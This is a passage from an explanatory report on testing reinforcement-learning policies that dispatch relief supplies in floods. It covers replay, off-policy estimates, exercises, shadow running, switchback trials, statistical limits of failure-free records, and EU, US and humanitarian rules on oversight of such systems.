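| Estimates from logged decisions | With enough comparable records, the policy's estimated reward is below the dispatchers' own average |
| Staff exercises | Staff approve a planted order onto a flooded road, or can't take over when the software fails |
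| Shadow running | The policy picks a road already recorded as closed, or treats a silent district as one with no needs |
| Advice in a live operation | The longest wait grows, or checking the advice makes trucks leave late |
| Limited delegation | A truck breaks a safety limit, even if it arrives unharmed |

### Replay of past storms

In a replay, a program feeds the records of a past storm to the policy hour by hour and scores its decisions. The recorded water levels remain valid whatever the policy does, because trucks don't affect them. The recorded stocks and requests don't remain valid, because they depend on what the dispatchers did.

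Suppose a dispatcher had one truck on Monday and sent it to Market. Tuesday's records show that Market has water and that Cape's 1,500 residents have none. In the replay, the policy sends Monday's truck to Cape instead. If the program loads Tuesday's records unchanged, Cape still appears to have no water, so the policy sends Tuesday's truck there too, and the program counts two useful deliveries. The second delivery would have been largely wasted, while Market's 5,000 residents went without water.

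To avoid this, the program must recalculate each district's stock from the policy's own deliveries. That requires assumptions about how fast people use water, how long trips take and how many residents collect supplies. The program then simulates the consequences of a real storm, as in the Hurricane Ian case. Balepur and colleagues point out that much reinforcement learning research on public policy assumes citizens comply, so its simulated outcomes will be wrong if distrust leads people to refuse.

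Road records have a similar problem, because dispatchers often learn that a road is closed only when a driver tries it. If nobody tried a flooded road, the records may show no closure, and a replay can reward the policy for sending a truck into deep water. The simulated flood may also differ from the real one. Sano and colleagues describe the Lido simulator's lagoon-side flooding after 2020 as counterfactual because the simulator leaves out the MOSE barrier.

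Replay still takes few resources and is good at exposing bad policies. Replay tests should also measure the harm done by unnecessary actions. When the learned policy was run with perfect forecasts in the Lido test, evacuated residents spent an average of about 42,000 person-hours per storm window away from homes that did not flood. Nearly all of that time came from evacuations that the emergency plan made mandatory and the policy could not change. Replay can therefore reveal problems in the plan as well as in the policy.

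### Estimates from logged decisions

Importance weighting uses the outcomes of real decisions, with no simulator. A past emergency counts for more if the new policy would have been likelier than the dispatchers to make the same decisions, and for less if it would have been less likely:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid o_{it})}{\mu(a_{it}\mid o_{it})}\right) R_i$$

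Here n is the number of past emergencies, T is the number of decisions in each, and R is the total reward calculated from the record. π is the probability that the policy would have made decision a given observation o, and μ is the probability that the dispatchers would have made it.

This works well for a single decision. Suppose dispatchers facing similar situations sent the truck to Cape 20 times, with an average reward of 8, and to Market 80 times, with an average reward of 5. The new policy would choose Cape 60% of the time. Each Cape record gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each Market record a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The new policy's estimated average reward is (20 × 3 × 8 + 80 × 0.5 × 5)/100 = 6.8, compared with the dispatchers' average of 5.6.

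Each emergency's weight is the product of the ratios for all its decisions. Suppose an emergency involves 20 decisions with two options each. Dispatchers choose evenly between the options, while the policy picks its preferred option 75% of the time. The ratio is 1.5 when the dispatchers made the policy's preferred choice and 0.5 when they didn't. A record with the preferred choice at all 20 decisions has a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and a record with none has a weight of about one millionth. A few records therefore dominate the average, and 1,000 logged emergencies give an estimate only about as precise as 12 equally weighted ones would. Few agencies have records of even 100 surges.

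Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it, because the capped records no longer count in full. A policy that always picks its preferred option is even harder to assess, because only records that match it at all 20 decisions count. Dispatchers choosing evenly between two options at each decision would produce such a record about once in a million emergencies.

Logs can't be used to assess choices that dispatchers never made, because μ is zero for those choices and their outcomes were never recorded. CoRe-MARL's policy, for example, can hold back local food to help a worse-off county. If no county has ever done that, the logs contain no evidence on whether it works.

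The logs must also contain everything that influenced both the decision and its outcome. Suppose dispatchers used a low road only when a driver had phoned to confirm it was dry. If the logs omit these calls, the road appears safe, and the estimate will be too high for a policy that uses the road without that confirmation.

Agencies can collect better data by having the software choose at random between two equally urgent deliveries and record the probability of each choice. The random choice is fair to residents, and the recorded probability makes μ known. The data can help compare vehicles or routes for single trips, but not whole strategies for a ten-day emergency.

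### Exercises and shadow running

In a staff exercise, dispatchers work with the policy in a control room while organisers feed them invented reports. The organisers can freeze a water gauge's reading, cut the connection or insert a dangerous order, and measure how long the staff take to respond. Sano and colleagues plan to have emergency managers judge their policy's recommendations in cases with competing priorities, limited resources and disrupted access. Such judgements can reveal advice that no manager would follow, but managers may also misjudge the effects of a recommendation they find credible. Exercises also poorly reproduce the strain on staff by the third night of a real emergency.

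In shadow running, the first test on live data, the policy receives the same reports as the dispatchers during a real operation, but its recommendations are only logged. If dispatchers can see the recommendations, the trial instead tests the policy as a source of advice. Afterwards, staff can check whether each recommended road was open when the truck would have reached it, how old the data were, and how often the policy had no usable observation.

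Shadow running can't show the cumulative effect of a policy's decisions. Suppose the policy would have emptied Hill's warehouse on the first day. The dispatchers don't, so on the second day the policy receives data showing a well-stocked warehouse. Because each decision starts from a situation that people have managed, the policy's mistakes never build up. A policy can therefore make reasonable recommendations throughout a shadow run and still perform badly once it controls the trucks.

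### Trials in live operations

To measure whether advice helps, an agency needs a comparison, preferably a randomised one. Randomising by district doesn't work well because the districts share trucks. If advice sends an extra truck to Cape, Market may lose one, and comparing the two districts will then exaggerate the benefit. A *switchback* trial alternates the whole operation between the old and new methods in randomly ordered blocks of time.

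The US ride-hailing company Lyft used this design to test reinforcement learning for matching drivers with passengers. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2024) describe weeks of switchback experiments in most of the company's markets. They estimate that the new method served millions more riders and brought in over $30 million in extra revenue each year. Lyft introduced it everywhere in 2021. This is strong evidence that a learned dispatch policy can improve a real operation, although the stakes are lower than in disaster relief because a bad match usually delays a passenger by only a few minutes.

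Such trials are possible because a city has thousands of similar trips a day, so researchers can detect a small improvement within weeks and switch the method off if it fails. The Swedish ambulance trial of risk-ranking software, which did not use reinforcement learning, still drew on 1,245 situations. A ten-day relief operation divided into 12-hour blocks gives only 20 observations, all from the same storm. These are not independent, because water delivered in one block reduces the need in the next.

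A food bank could host a useful intermediate trial. Its branches could alternate weekly between equal sharing and a learned policy, which would give 52 blocks in a year. The researchers could exclude the first few days of each week from the comparison, so that food sent under the previous method has time to arrive. Such a trial would test the data, the software and the staff's habits under real conditions, but not how the policy performs in a flood.

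In limited delegation, the policy directs a few trucks without approval for each order. A sensible start would be daytime trips on high roads carrying supplies that aren't urgent, with a dispatcher able to recall any truck. Success on these trips is little evidence that the policy is safe on low roads at night, so each extension needs its own trial. Near misses count as failures. If the limit is 30 cm of water and a truck gets through 35 cm, that is a failure because the next truck might not get through.

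### What a run of successes can prove

Even a perfect record in a small number of storms leaves room for a high failure rate. If a policy fails in a share p of storms, the chance of no failures in 18 independent storms is (1 − p)¹⁸. The highest failure rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{18} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/18} \approx 0.15$$

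A policy that has not failed in 18 storms could still have a failure rate as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. One failure among the 18 raises that upper limit to about 24%. An agency needs 59 storms without a failure to lower the limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. On a coast with two serious surges a year, observing 299 storms would take about 150 years.

The storms also have to be independent. The 18 Lido windows may not be, because one long storm could supply more than one window. If 18 failure-free windows came from only nine storms, the limit would be 28%. Counting deliveries instead of storms doesn't make the sample independent, because a thousand safe deliveries may all come from one storm with no stuck gauge or regional power cut.

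Simulating more storms is easy, but a thousand simulated storms without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulator. Trials alone therefore can't show that disastrous failures are rare enough. The agency also needs limits that contain the damage when the policy fails, such as a cap on the number of trucks on low-lying roads.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Point 5(d) of its Annex III covers AI used to dispatch or prioritise emergency first response services, including police, firefighters and medical aid. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) adds that these services may include disaster operation centres and organisations that provide search, rescue and evacuation. Neither text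 mentions supply distribution, and member states decide which organisations count as emergency services.

On its *Essential Services* page, the Commission classes as high-risk a system that recommends how to allocate staff against a wildfire, even though people make the final decision. Keeping a dispatcher in charge therefore doesn't take a policy out of the category. The Commission treats general flood forecasting as outside point 5(d), but includes tools that interpret flood risk in advance to help prioritise resources. Such a tool is exempt if human analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the priorities.

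On this reading, a policy that recommends evacuations, as on the Lido, would probably be high-risk, but one that only sends bottled water to distribution points probably would not be, unless national law treats the organisation running it as an emergency service. If the policy also sent medical teams with the supplies, it would be much closer to the wording of the Act.

A policy could also become high-risk under point 5(a), which covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether individuals are eligible for essential assistance, or to grant or reduce it. Ranking housebound residents for home deliveries resembles the guidelines' example of a high-risk system that allocates scarce home-care hours. Dividing water between districts is different because it involves no judgement about any individual.

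These interpretations could still change, because the guidelines the Commission published on 19 May 2026 are a draft. The Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system in use before that date is subject to them only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An agency that retrains its policy after every storm season should find out early whether retraining counts as a significant change.

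Field trials can begin sooner, because Article 60 of the Act lets developers test Annex III systems in real conditions before putting them into service, under a written testing plan. A test can last six months, with one possible extension of six months, and many coasts would have no surge in that time. The Article also requires that people can disregard or reverse the system's decisions. This suits a policy that only gives advice, but it is difficult to meet when the policy directs trucks itself, because a later delivery cannot undo the harm of a day without water.

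### US federal requirements

The main federal rules are in a memorandum from the White House budget office, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, among other things, health and safety or access to critical government services. AI for safety-critical functions of emergency services is also presumed to be high-impact. A learned policy that allocates drinking water for FEMA would very likely qualify, whether or not a dispatcher approves its allocations. The memorandum doesn't bind states or counties that run their own distribution.

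Federal agencies had until April 2026 to document seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

| Practice | What it would involve for a dispatch policy |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Trials that reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Comparison with the existing process, an independent internal review and a signature from the official who accepts the risk |
| Ongoing monitoring | Checks for changes in the data, the system or the conditions of use |
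| Operator training | Regular training on this particular system |
| Human oversight | Clear accountability and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Timely human review for people whom a decision harms, where appropriate |
| Public feedback | A way for users and residents to comment |

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

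Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. People affected should be able to opt out "when possible". This provision suits chatbots better than relief distribution, because a resident of Cape can't opt out of the plan that determines where the trucks go. An agency could instead tell local officials about the pilot in advance and let them withdraw their district.

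The memorandum's definition of AI includes reinforcement learning but excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. The seven practices would therefore not apply to a simple rule such as equal sharing, although such a rule can also leave a district without water. An agency would benefit from putting its simple rule through the same trials, since it needs those results for the comparison.

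### Humanitarian organisations' own rules

Relief organisations also set their own rules. The UN's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System* (2022) apply to its agencies, including the World Food Programme. They require that people be able to override an AI system, and state that, as a rule, organisations must not hand over life-and-death decisions to one. Choosing which district to supply first during a severe water shortage can be such a decision. A policy that advises a dispatcher therefore fits these principles much better than one that acts alone.

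The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement's principle of impartiality, which many other relief groups share, requires aid to be given according to need alone, starting with the most urgent cases. A reward that includes transport cost can conflict with this principle. An agency can check for this during the replay stage by raising the cost of a trip to Cape in the simulator while keeping its residents' needs and the travel time the same. If Cape then drops down the list, the policy is giving its residents lower priority because they are expensive to reach.
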